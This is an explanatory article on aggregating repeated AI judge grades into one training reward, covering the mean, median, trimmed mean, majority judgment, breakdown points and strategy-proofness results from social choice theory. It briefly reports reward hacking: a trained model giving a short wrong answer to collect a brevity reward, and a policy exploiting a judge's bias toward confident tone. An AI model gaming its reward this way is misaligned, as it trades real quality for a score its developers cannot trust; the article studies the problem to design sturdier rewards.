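# Mean, median and other ways to combine AI judge grades when a model is trained to score well

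## What are repeated judge grades, and how can they be combined into one reward?

After a language model's initial training, developers improve it partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A program can score a sum by checking the answer, or code by running tests. No such check exists for medical advice, essays or legal memos, so developers often have a second language model score them. This second model is called the judge, and the number it gives is a grade. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a way of choosing outputs.

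The same judge may grade the same output 8 on one call and 6 on the next, and two different judges may differ by even more. Developers can collect several grades by calling one judge repeatedly (repeated grades) or by calling several judges (a panel). Training uses one reward per output, so an aggregation rule combines the grades into a single number. The mean is the usual choice, and the median, the trimmed mean and the minimum are common alternatives. These rules differ in how much a single high or low grade affects the reward. The difference matters most during training, because a policy trained to raise the reward comes to produce more of the outputs that the rule scores too high.

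### How a judge produces a grade

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, describe a judge as a language model, a rubric that specifies what to grade and on which scale, and a parser, the short program that extracts a number from the model's text. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, used a typical arrangement. Their prompt contained a question, one output and an instruction to grade the output from 1 to 10. The parser took the last whole number in the reply and called the judge again, up to three times, if the reply did not end in a valid grade.

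When the judge's text is malformed or the judge refuses to answer, the parser may record a zero that has nothing to do with the quality of the output. Acharya and colleagues counted such failures across 13 judges and found average rates of 0.59% on one benchmark and 3.38% on another. The smallest judge failed on a third of the multilingual prompts.

Most variation between calls comes from random sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text (a token), and software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1, the software draws each token in proportion to its probability. If the judge assigns 50% to "8", 30% to "7" and 20% to "6", about half of all calls return 8 and the rest return 7 or 6. The mean of many calls approaches 7.3, the probability-weighted average of the three grades. Lail and Markham took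 the mean of eight calls for this reason.

A single call can also give that average. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, computed it from the probabilities the judge gave to the digits 1 to 5 at the position where the grade appears. This works only if the company that runs the judge exposes those probabilities, and some do not.

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which is 8 for the judge above, but the grade may still vary in practice. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, gives different outputs for the same input when it processes requests in batches of a different size. Temperature 0 also discards information, because the grade is 8 whether the judge gave that token a probability of 50% or 99%.

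Asking the judge to reason before it grades narrows the spread of its probabilities across grades. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this with GPT-4o on a standard set of graded outputs. With grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was 0.103 when the judge graded at once and 0.039 when it explained itself first. They interpret this as the judge committing to one line of reasoning, which the grade then follows. If so, the narrow spread partly hides uncertainty about which reasoning the judge will write, and a new call with different reasoning could still give a different grade.

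### Noise, lasting differences and shared error

A bookkeeping equation helps to keep the causes of error apart. It is an illustration, not a result from the literature on judges. Write the grade that judge $j$ gives to one output on its $k$-th call as

$$g_{jk} = q + s + b_j + e_{jk}$$

where $q$ is the grade the output deserves, $s$ is an error that every judge makes on this output, $b_j$ is the lasting error of judge $j$ on it, and $e_{jk}$ is the random noise of that one call.

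Call noise, $e_{jk}$, is the easiest to reduce. If it is independent from call to call, averaging $n$ calls divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so averaging eight calls leaves about 35% of the standard deviation of a single call.

More calls do not change $b_j$. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among a set of models, while human voters had ranked it fourth. Calling GPT-4 a hundred times would presumably repeat the error. Lasting differences between judges also carry over into the models they train. Liu and colleagues trained the same small model under five different judges, holding the rubrics and the training method fixed. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, against 0.257 for the untrained one, so the choice of judge mattered roughly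 as much as training did. A judge model also scored the answers there, which might have favoured some of the five. But the range was at least as wide, 0.345 to 0.406, on a set of multiple-choice science questions that need no judge.

The shared error $s$ moves every grade by the same amount, so it creates no spread. The grades can agree closely and all be wrong, and a rule that sees only the grades cannot detect or remove the error. Whether $b_j$ also acts as a shared error depends on how the developer collects the grades. In a panel, $b_j$ differs from judge to judge and shows up as disagreement, but when one judge grades repeatedly, the same $b_j$ is in every grade and behaves exactly like a shared error.

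### How the reward steers the policy

The simplest use of a reward is best-of-n selection. The policy writes $n$ outputs for a prompt, the judge or panel grades each one, and the developer keeps the output with the highest reward. This does not change the policy. Lail and Markham's test has this form with $n = 4$. Each question came with four outputs, one of them known to be best, and the method succeeded when that output alone had the highest mean grade.

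Even this mild procedure favours errors. Take $n$ outputs of identical quality whose rewards carry independent, bell-shaped noise. The winner is then the output with the luckiest noise, and its reward exceeds its true quality by about 1.0 standard deviation on average when $n$ is 4 and by about 1.8 when $n$ is 16. (These are textbook values for the largest of several normal draws.)

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, does change the model. As *OR Else* (2026) recounts, the method first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which later used it at larger scale for its reasoning model R1. The policy writes a group of outputs to one prompt, often eight, and each output $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. The method then computes an advantage for each output:

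$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Training makes every token in an output more likely if the output's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With rewards of 7, 6, 6 and 5, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

Only comparisons within the group count, so a judge that grades everything two points too low does no harm when the panel's grades are combined by the mean. It lowers every reward by the same amount, which cancels when the method subtracts $\mu$. The same judge can do harm under the median. If it always gives the lowest of three grades, the median is the lower of the other two, which makes the panel stricter than its designer intended.

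The division by $\sigma$ has a larger effect. Suppose seven of eight outputs receive 7.0 and the eighth receives 7.1. The eighth then has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if its reward were 10. A tenth of a point of noise therefore affects the policy as much as three points of real quality. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, compare this with Dr. GRPO, a variant that uses $R_i - \mu$ without the division, so a small gap in reward gives a small advantage.

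If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Bay and Yearick studied rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ outputs in a group get the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, they estimated that 44% of groups would have equal rewards when $G$ is 8.

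Judge grades have more than two levels, but ties remain common. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures ties by the share of output pairs in a group that receive identical rewards. In its example, six of eight outputs receive 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. The aggregation rule affects how often ties occur. With five whole-number grades from 1 to 10, the median can take only ten values, while the mean can take 46. Lail and Markham found that the tie rate fell from 20.4% with one judge call to 4.5% with the mean of eight calls.

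None of this guarantees that a higher reward means a better output. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising true quality, or while lowering it. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, for example, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. Asked for the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21, the trained model wrote only "1", in eight tokens. The correct answer is 4, so the model earned the reward for brevity but missed the one for correctness, which was harder to earn.

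In that case the two rewards measured different things, and adding them let a high score on the easy one make up for a low score on the hard one. A similar problem can arise when several judges grade the same quality. If the policy finds a flaw in one judge, such as a bias toward confident tone, that judge becomes a fooled judge, meaning it gives the output a higher grade than the output deserves. The aggregation rule determines whether the fooled judge's grade affects the reward.

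### The first panels and the rules they used

Panels of judges came into common use through 2024 work by Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, who credit Li and others with an earlier multi-judge method from 2023. They wanted to evaluate models, not train them, and replaced GPT-4, then the standard judge, with three smaller models from three companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On another set, Haiku alone reached 0.873, slightly above the panel's 0.867.

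This panel used the mean in only one of its three settings, a comparison of chat models graded from 1 to 5, where three judges often produced no clear majority. In the two question-answering settings, the judges marked answers right or wrong and the majority decided. A majority vote over an odd number of 0-or-1 grades is the median, so the panel used both the mean and the median. Later papers, including ROPOLL, describe its rule as the mean.

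Since then, practice has varied with the task. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, takes the median of three judges' grades because each judge decides concrete yes-or-no points. If two judges find that a memo meets a requirement and one does not, the median is 1, while the mean is 0.67, a grade no judge gave. When a judge is excluded because it comes from the same vendor as the model under test, the benchmark takes the mean of the other two. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) uses the mean of three judges and reports that the median offered no clear advantage because the judges agreed so closely. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accepts a database query only if every judge accepts it, which is equivalent to taking the minimum of 0-or-1 grades.

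The choice of rule makes no difference when the grades agree, but in DLawBench they often disagreed. Using the mean instead of the median would have changed more than half of the panel scores by over 0.05 in the two categories that call for the most professional judgment.

### The rules on one list of grades

Take five grades of one output: 8, 7, 7, 6 and 2. The results below are direct calculations from the definitions.

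The **mean** is the sum of the grades divided by their number, here 30 / 5 = 6. Every grade has equal weight, so changing any one grade by one point changes the mean by 0.2.

The **median** is the middle grade after sorting, here 7. Changing the 2 to a 5 or a 0 would not affect it. With an even number of grades, the median is usually the mean of the two middle ones.

The **trimmed mean** is the mean of the grades left after dropping a fixed number of the highest and the same number of the lowest. Dropping one at each end leaves 7, 7 and 6, which have a mean of 6.67. Sports juries have long used this rule to guard against partisan judges.

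The **minimum** is the lowest grade, 2. The minimum and the median are order statistics, meaning they are defined by their position in the sorted list of grades. With an odd number of grades, each is always a grade that some judge gave.

The **mean minus the standard deviation** lowers the reward when the grades disagree. The standard deviation of the list is 2.10, which gives a reward of 3.90. A designer can adjust the penalty by subtracting a larger or smaller multiple of the standard deviation. Under this rule, an output can lose reward when a judge raises its grade. Raising the top grade from 8 to 10 increases the mean to 6.4, but it also increases the standard deviation to 2.58, so the reward falls to 3.82. Wang and colleagues used a variant that counts only the deviations below the mean. It gives 4.21 on the original list, and raising the 8 to a 10 increases the reward to 4.42.

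Liu and colleagues weight each judge's grade by how concentrated its probabilities are, so a judge that puts all its probability on one digit counts for more than a judge split between 2 and 5. They also remove an output from the GRPO comparison if the judges disagree by more than a set amount. Acharya and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the grades. It is useful when each judge grades several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, because it treats each judge's set of grades as a single point. If each judge gives only one grade, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median.

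With two grades, several of these distinctions disappear. The median of 8 and 4 is their mean, 6, so comparing the mean and median requires at least three grades, and DLawBench's switch to the mean for two judges doesn't change the result. Trimming one grade from each end leaves no grades to average. For any pair, the mean minus the standard deviation equals the minimum, here 6 − 2 = 4.

### Majority judgment

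Two outputs often have the same median grade. Majority judgment ranks the output with the higher median first and breaks ties by removing one median grade from each output's list and comparing the medians of the remaining grades, repeating this until they differ. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, designed the method for elections and for juries in sport, music and wine, partly because it makes it hard for a grader to gain by misreporting.

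If one output has the grades 9, 8, 7, 6, 2 and another has 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, both medians are 7. Majority judgment breaks the tie by removing the 7 from each list, which leaves 9, 8, 6, 2 and 9, 8, 4, 3. Each list now has two middle grades, and majority judgment always takes the lower one. The first output wins because its lower middle grade is 6 and the second's is 4. Ranking by the minimum grade would put the second output first, since 3 is higher than 2.

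Majority judgment takes the lower of the two middle grades, whereas the usual convention, which the statistician Francis Galton proposed in 1907, is to average them. Balinski and Laraki chose the lower grade because it rewards consensus. If two judges both give one output a 6 but give another a 9 and a 4, the lower middle grades are 6 and 4, so the output they agree on ranks first. Averaging would give the disputed output 6.5 and rank it first instead. With two judges, the lower middle grade is the minimum, so majority judgment compares the minimum first.

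Majority judgment puts the outputs in order, but GRPO needs numerical rewards. One solution is to use each output's rank in its group as the reward, from 8 for the best of eight down to 1 for the worst. Two outputs tie only if their sorted grades are identical, so nearly every group gives the policy something to learn from. However, ranks discard the distances between outputs. By the GRPO formula, the best of eight ranked outputs always has an advantage of 1.53 and the worst −1.53, whether the outputs differ greatly or hardly at all.

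Balinski and Laraki also describe a way to write the whole comparison as one number, with the median before the decimal point and the successive tie-breaking grades after it, two digits each. The two outputs above become 7.06080209 and 7.04080309. The difference between a median of 7 and a median of 4 is then much larger than any tie-break difference. But in a group where every median is 7, dividing by the standard deviation makes the tie-break differences as large as differences between medians would usually be.

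### How many bad grades a rule can withstand

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that survive bad data. A standard measure in this field is a rule's breakdown point, the smallest share of the grades that someone must corrupt to move the result without limit. For the mean, it is one grade out of $n$, because one large enough grade can move the mean by any amount. Acharya and colleagues state that for the median it is half of the grades, rounded up, or three out of five.

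The other values follow from the definitions. A trimmed mean that drops $h$ grades at each end withstands $h$ bad grades and breaks at $h + 1$. Its breakdown point reaches one half, the value Acharya and colleagues give for it, only when it drops everything except the middle and so becomes the median. The table shows each rule's result on the original list and after the lone 2 becomes a 10.

| Rule | 8, 7, 7, 6, 2 | 10, 8, 7, 7, 6 | Breakdown point, five grades |
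|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.00 | 7.60 | 1/5 |
| Median | 7 | 7 | 3/5 |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 6.67 | 7.33 | 2/5 |
| Minimum | 2 | 6 | 1/5 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 3.90 | 6.24 | 1/5 |
| Majority judgment (first median) | 7 | 7 | 3/5 |

For majority judgment, the figure covers only the first median. If two outputs tie on that median, one altered grade can decide which ranks higher.

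The measure needs some care with judges because grades usually have a minimum and a maximum. Acharya and colleagues prove that the mean has unbounded error whenever any judge on the panel is liable to fail, however large the panel. Their proof lets the bad grade grow with the size of the panel, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 10. On that scale, one bad grade among five moves the mean by at most 1.8 points, which is still enough to reorder a group of similar outputs, and one among twenty moves it by at most 0.45. Their model also covers parsers that return numbers outside the scale, but a developer can block those with a simple range check.

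The breakdown point also doesn't distinguish between errors that raise the result and errors that lower it. The minimum of five grades has the worst possible breakdown point, 1/5, because a single stray zero ruins the result. But pushing the minimum up without limit would require raising all five grades.

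## Which rules stop the graders themselves from gaming the result?

The breakdown point covers bad grades from any cause. A narrower problem is a grader who wants a particular result and picks a bad grade to suit the rule. Balinski and Laraki's *Judge : Don't Vote!* recalls the pairs figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics, where a French judge said she had favoured the Russian pair over the Canadians under pressure from above, and later denied it. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine opinions, has theorems about which rules leave such a grader nothing to gain. The answer depends on what graders want, so each theorem below comes with an assumption about their aims. All of them are about strategic graders, which is a different problem from the graded model adapting to the rule during training.

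### How one grader exploits the mean

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) points out that a grader who finds the mean too low can raise it by reporting a higher grade than they believe, and one who finds it too high can lower it by reporting a lower grade. Suppose three graders believe that an output deserves 5, 5 and 8. If they report honestly, the mean is 6, but the third grader can raise it to about 6.67 by reporting 10. The only graders who can't gain by misreporting are those who are content with the mean and those whose honest grade is already at the end of the scale.

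Graders have many opportunities to do this with real scores. Balinski and Laraki took the grades that nine judges gave six skaters at a 2001 championship and asked how the second judge could have changed the result by misreporting her grades if the mean had decided the order. Her own order was Eldredge, Li, Honda, Weiss, Savoie, Tamura. The table shows the misreports they found. The medians are calculated from the same nine sets of grades.

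| Skater | Her grade, then her misreport | Mean before and after | Median before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eldredge | 11.6, 12.0 | 11.42, 11.47 | 11.4, 11.4 |
| Li | 11.2, 11.9 | 10.93, 11.01 | 10.9, 10.9 |
| Savoie | 10.8, 10.2 | 10.81, 10.74 | 10.8, 10.8 |
| Weiss | 11.1, 11.4 | 10.73, 10.77 | 10.8, 10.8 |
| Honda | 11.2, 11.8 | 10.72, 10.79 | 10.8, 10.8 |
| Tamura | 10.8, 10.2 | 10.64, 10.58 | 10.7, 10.6 |

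Her false grades move Savoie from third to fifth and lift Honda above Weiss, so the mean grades rank the skaters in exactly her order. They would be hard to spot, because none differs from her honest grade by more than 0.7 points on a 12-point scale and they still rank the skaters as she honestly would. Each of the other eight judges could have imposed their own order in the same way.

The medians barely react. The only one that changes is Tamura's, and it moves away from the 10.8 that the judge thought he deserved.

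### Why the median resists

A rule is strategy-proof if no grader can bring the result closer to their true grade by misreporting. To prove that the median is strategy-proof, let $t$ be a grader's true grade and $m$ the median when that grader reports $t$.

- If $m = t$, the grader already has the ideal result.
- If $m > t$, the grader sits below the middle. Any other report up to $m$ leaves the median where it is, and a report above $m$ can only leave it there or raise it, which takes it further from $t$.
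- If $m < t$, the same argument applies with the directions reversed.

Under a strategy-proof rule, an honest report serves a grader at least as well as any other, whatever the other graders do. For example, if the true grades are 5, 5 and 8, the median is 5, and the grader who favors 8 cannot change that by reporting 10. That grader may still dislike the result, because strategy-proofness only guarantees that lying won't improve it.

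The argument also applies to graders acting as a group. Graders above the median who all want it higher gain nothing by raising their grades together, and a group with members on both sides of the median cannot move it without making the result worse for some of them. Balinski and Laraki state this group version for every order statistic.

The proof assumes only that each grader has one favourite result and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The proof doesn't use exact distances, so it still holds for a grader who minds a result one point too high more than a result three points too low.

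### Moulin's theorem and the impossibility it avoids

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies when graders may have any preferences. It shows that every strategy-proof rule with three or more possible results is a dictatorship, in which one fixed grader always gets their favourite.

The median can be gamed too. Suppose a reviewer thinks a memo deserves 9, but would rather see it fail with a 3 and be rewritten than pass with a mediocre 6. The other two grades are 3 and 6. An honest 9 would make the median 6, so the reviewer does better by giving a false 3, which lowers the median to 3. These preferences have two peaks, so the proof above doesn't apply.

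In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out what becomes possible when preferences are single-peaked. Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, set out his result as follows. Consider rules that use only each grader's favourite grade and treat all graders alike. Such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if there are $n+1$ fixed numbers $\alpha_0 \le \dots \le \alpha_n$ such that the result is always

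$$\text{median}(r_1, \dots, r_n, \alpha_0, \dots, \alpha_n)$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the reported grades. The fixed numbers act like extra votes that the designer casts before anyone grades, and so the literature calls them phantoms. Together with the real grades they make $2n+1$ numbers, which is always odd, so there is always a single middle one.

Different phantoms give different rules. The table shows examples in which three graders give 2, 8 and 9 on a scale from 1 to 10. Each result is the median of seven numbers, the three grades and four phantoms.

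| Phantoms | Resulting rule | Result for 2, 8, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10, 10 | Ordinary median | 8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 10 | Minimum | 2 |
| 1, 10, 10, 10 | Maximum | 9 |
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | Median with evenly spaced phantoms | 7 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | Constant: always 6 | 6 |

No choice of phantoms gives the mean, or a trimmed mean that averages more than one grade, so the theorem excludes both.

Moulin worked with a continuous scale. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) proves versions of his result for any subset of the number line, which includes a scale of whole-number grades. The "only if" half of the result also requires that graders be free to weigh errors above and below their favourite grade differently. *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) shows that if graders care only about distance,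 so that one point too high is as bad as one point too low, a few more rules become strategy-proof. These are generalized medians with jumps at certain points, and they still do not include the ordinary mean.

### Order statistics, and how many graders can move them

Balinski and Laraki reached a smaller family because they also required that the result be the shared grade when all graders agree, and that it rise whenever every grader raises their grade. Phantoms inside the scale break the second requirement. With phantoms at 1, 4, 7 and 10, the grades 2, 8 and 9 give 7, and the result is still 7 if every grader goes up by a point. That leaves only phantoms at the ends of the scale, which always produce an order statistic. Balinski and Laraki prove that the order statistics are the only strategy-proof rules that meet their conditions.

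By this standard the minimum, the maximum and the median are equally good. To choose among them, Balinski and Laraki counted how many graders can move the result. Suppose the five grades are 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2. Under the mean, every grader can raise or lower the result. Under the median, the graders at 9, 7 and 6 can lower it, and those at 6, 4 and 2 can raise it. Only the grader at 6 can do both, and that grader already has the result they want. The others can only move the result further from the grade they gave, which they wouldn't want to do if that grade was honest.

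That is reassuring if graders want the result near their true grade, but a bribed or partisan grader may want it as high or as low as possible. For such graders, Balinski and Laraki define the probability of effective manipulation. They assume that each grader has some probability p of wanting to raise the result and otherwise wants to lower it. The measure is the largest expected share of graders who can do what they want, across all sets of grades and all values of p. The table applies their definitions to five graders.

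| Rule | Can lower the result | Can raise it | Worst-case share who can do as they wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 60% |
| Minimum | 5 | 1 | 100% |

Among the rules that meet their conditions, the order statistics have the smallest possible total in the two middle columns, $n+1$, and the mean has the largest, $2n$. The median and the minimum differ in the last column. Under the minimum, if all the graders want a low result, any one of them can produce it alone. Balinski and Laraki prove that the middlemost rules, which are the median when the number of graders is odd, make this worst-case share as small as possible. For the median it is $(n+1)/2n$, which falls towards one half as the panel grows.

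The trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It limits the effect of a single extreme grade, but a grader whose grade isn't dropped can still gain by exaggerating. If the grades are 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, dropping the highest and lowest gives a trimmed mean of 5.67, and the grader who gave the 7 can raise it to 6 by reporting 8.

### When everyone exaggerates

A single dishonest grader shifts the mean. The result when all the graders are dishonest follows from the definitions, if each grader wants the mean as close as possible to their true grade and they all keep adjusting their reports until nobody can gain by a further change.

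The honest grades are again 5, 5 and 8. If the third grader reports 10, the mean rises to 6.67. That is too high for the other two, who can lower their reports until the mean is 5, for example by reporting 2 and 3. The third grader is already at the top of the scale and cannot respond, so the mean stays at 5, which is worse for that grader than the 6 that honest reporting would have given.

In general, once nobody can gain by changing their report, every grader whose true grade is above the result reports 10 and every grader whose true grade is below it reports 1. Only a grader whose true grade equals the result can report anything in between. If $k$ of the $n$ graders report 10 and the rest report 1, the mean is $1 + 9k/n$. Counting the true grades and these values on each side of the result shows that the result is the median of the true grades and $n+1$ evenly spaced phantoms, $1, 1 +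 9/n, \dots, 10$. So when graders all exaggerate in this way, the mean gives the same result as one of Moulin's strategy-proof rules gives when they report honestly. For true grades of 2, 8 and 9, that result is 7, while the honest mean is 6.33.

This makes exaggeration less harmful than it first seems, but the graders' reports lose most of their information. Nearly all of them are 1s and 10s, so a developer can no longer tell an 8 from a 9. Using the evenly spaced phantoms directly gives the same result and keeps the honest grades. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe how to write every rule in Moulin's family as a curve. For evenly spaced phantoms on a scale from 0 to 1, this makes the result the highest number $y$ such that at least a share $y$ of the graders gave $y$ or more.

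### What honesty costs in accuracy

If graders would have been honest anyway, a strategy-proof rule such as the median can give a result further from their grades than necessary. How much further depends on how distance is measured. The median minimizes the total distance to all the grades, so no rule does better by that measure. The mean minimizes the total squared distance, which gives large misses more weight. The median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so its total squared distance is at most twice the mean's.

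Divided panels come close to that limit. Suppose five of nine graders give 10 and four give 1. The median is 10, with squared distances from the grades that add up to 324, and the mean is 6, with a total of 180. The median would also drop to 1 if one of the five switched from 10 to 1. The rule with evenly spaced phantoms gives 6, the same as the mean, and is still strategy-proof. *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions* similarly concludes, in general terms, that strategy-proof rules can handle polarized graders better and stay closer to the grades once a designer drops Balinski and Laraki's requirement that the result must rise whenever every grade does.

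However, the even spacing makes high results hard to reach. With nine graders, a result of at least 8 needs seven of them to give 8 or more, while a result of at least 3 needs only two to give 3 or more. The rule behaves almost like a minimum near the top of the scale and almost like a maximum near the bottom. It therefore compresses the differences among good outputs, and late-stage training depends on those differences.

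### Graders who care about the order

So far we have assumed that each grader's goal is a particular grade for one output. Often the goal is more about which output ranks first. For instance, a grader trying to influence training under GRPO would focus on how the outputs in a group compare.

Even the median can be gamed by a grader who cares only about which output ranks first. Suppose output A has the grades 5, 7 and 8, and output B has 4, 6 and 9. The medians are 7 and 6, so A wins. The grader who gave A the 7 also gave B the 9, and so prefers B. By changing the 7 to a 1, this grader lowers A's median to 5 and puts B first. A's median is now further from the grade this grader thinks A deserves, but the grader cares only about the order.

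Balinski and Laraki prove that no rule meeting their conditions is strategy-proof in this sense. They also show that, among these rules, only the order statistics give partial protection. Under them, a grader who disagrees with the order can sometimes lower the winner or sometimes raise the loser, but never both. Suppose A finished above B but the grader graded B above A. The grader can lower A only if their grade for A is at or above A's result, and can raise B only if their grade for B is at or below B's result. If both were true, the grader would have graded A above B. The grader in the example above could lower A but not raise B, because B's median was already below the 9. Under the mean, the same grader could have done both, unless one of the grades was already at the end of the scale.

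Tied medians weaken the protection further. In the skating example, Savoie, Honda and Weiss all had a median of 10.8, and the second judge's misreports left all three medians unchanged. Majority judgment breaks such ties by looking at the next grades out from the middle. On the honest grades, it ranks the three Savoie, Honda, Weiss. Her misreports change the order to Honda, Weiss, Savoie, which is the order she wanted. (This result is calculated from the published grades; Balinski and Laraki don't discuss it.) So when many outputs share a median, majority judgment can be as open to manipulation by a determined grader as the mean.

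### Graders with other preferences

The reviewer who preferred a 3 to a 6 shows that single-peakedness can fail. Arribillaga and Massó compared how manipulable strategy-proof rules become when it does. They call one rule more manipulable than another if each grader can gain by misreporting under every preference where the other rule allows it, and under some further preferences. By this test, the ordinary median with an odd number of graders is among the most manipulable rules in Moulin's family. So is every other order statistic except the minimum and the maximum, which do better.

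The reason is that a grader's own report rules out some results under the minimum but none under the median. Take a grader whose favourite result is 3 but who prefers 9 to 6, and suppose the other grades are 6 and 9. Under the median, an honest 3 gives 6 and a false 9 gives 9, so the grader gains by lying. Under the minimum, an honest 3 guarantees a result of 3 or less, so the grader's preference for 9 over 6 has no effect. Because the median leaves every result possible whatever one grader reports, any departure from single-peaked preferences can matter.

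Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by asking how much a grader must know to manipulate a rule safely. A false report may help or hurt the grader, depending on the other grades. Yoshimura calls a manipulation safe if, given the reports the grader has seen, it can never do worse than honesty and sometimes does better. A rule's resistance is the smallest number of other reports a grader must see before a safe manipulation becomes possible.

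If a rule in Moulin's family returns any grade on which all graders agree, it has at least one phantom at each end of the scale, and these two cancel out. If $\ell$ of the remaining $n-1$ phantoms are at the bottom of the scale and $r$ are at the top, the rule's resistance is $1 + \min(\ell, r)$. With five graders, the median has two of these phantoms at each end, so its resistance is 3 and a grader must see three of the other four reports. The minimum has all four at the bottom, so its resistance is 1.

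Under the minimum, knowing one other report can be enough for a grader to misreport without risk. Suppose a grader's favourite result is 9, but the grader would rather have a 3 than a 4, 5 or 6. If the grader learns that someone else reported 6, reporting 9 honestly cannot produce a result above 6. Reporting 3 instead turns any result from 4 to 6 into a 3 and doesn't change lower results, so it cannot hurt the grader. Yoshimura proves that for an odd number of graders, the median has the highest resistance of any rule that treats graders equally, respects unanimity and keeps the current winner when another grader switches to it.

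The two findings are compatible. Graders can game the median under more kinds of preference, but they need to know more about the other graders to do so without risk. Yoshimura's measure is probably more relevant for judges that never see each other's grades, and it favours the median.

### Missing graders and merged panels

Majority judgment has drawn a different kind of criticism, which concerns who takes part. Kemm (2023), in *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections*, gives the example of 21 pupils choosing between a high ropes course and the zoo, with four possible grades: Cool!, Nice, Ok and Help, no! Ten pupils are eager, ten are the opposite and one is neutral. The following grades fit Kemm's description:

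| Pupils | Ropes course | Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 eager | Cool! | Nice |
| 10 reluctant | Ok | Help, no! |
| 1 neutral | Ok | Nice |

Twenty of the 21 pupils prefer the ropes course, but the zoo wins because its median grade is "Nice" and the ropes course's is "Ok". If one eager pupil had stayed at home, the lower of the zoo's two middle grades would have been "Help, no!" and the ropes course would have won. That pupil would have done better by not voting, which voting theorists call the no-show paradox.

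A panel of judges can run into the same problem with far fewer graders. Suppose two judges give output A a 3 and a 5, and output B a 2 and an 8. If the lower of two grades counts as the median, A wins by 3 to 2. A third judge now gives A a 7 and B a 6. This judge prefers A, but the medians become 5 and 6, so B wins. A language model judge's grade can go missing without any tactical intent, for example when the parser finds no valid grade in the reply. A parsing failure could then change the winner to the output that the missing judge preferred.

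Under the median, merging two panels that both rank A first can also make B the winner. Suppose one panel of three gives A the grades 1, 8 and 8 and B three 7s, and another gives A 1, 3 and 3 and B 2, 2 and 7. A wins in both panels, with medians of 8 against 7 and 3 against 2. When each answer's six grades are pooled, the lower middle grade is 3 for A and 7 for B, so B wins. The encyclopedia entry *Majority judgment* lists both failings, under the names participation and consistency. The mean has neither, because a grader who gives A more than B always adds more to A's total, and if A has the higher total in each panel, it also has the higher combined total.

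Balinski and Laraki proved that the no-show paradox disappears when there are only three grades, and Kemm gives a quick argument. If the grades are positive, neutral and negative, an output's score under majority judgment is its number of positive grades when these outnumber the negative ones, and otherwise minus its number of negative grades. A new grader who places A above B therefore never lowers A's score or raises B's. But a three-grade scale discards most of what a judge can express about outputs of similar quality.

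A developer can also keep the number of grades fixed. *Grading and ranking a large number of candidates* (Laraki and Varloot, 2023) studies juries in which each member grades only some of the candidates. One of its methods predicts each missing grade from information about the grader and the candidate, then applies an order statistic to the full set of grades. The predictions can correct for a jury that happened to contain generous or severe members, and no candidate's result depends on how many members graded them. The result is less reliable if the predictions are inaccurate.

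### Several qualities at once

Judges often grade several linked things, and applying a rule to each one separately can give inconsistent results. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, where GDP must equal the product of the other two. Each expert's figures meet this condition. But the median output per worker (106,000 euros) times the median number of workers (26 million) is 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP is 2,900 billion.

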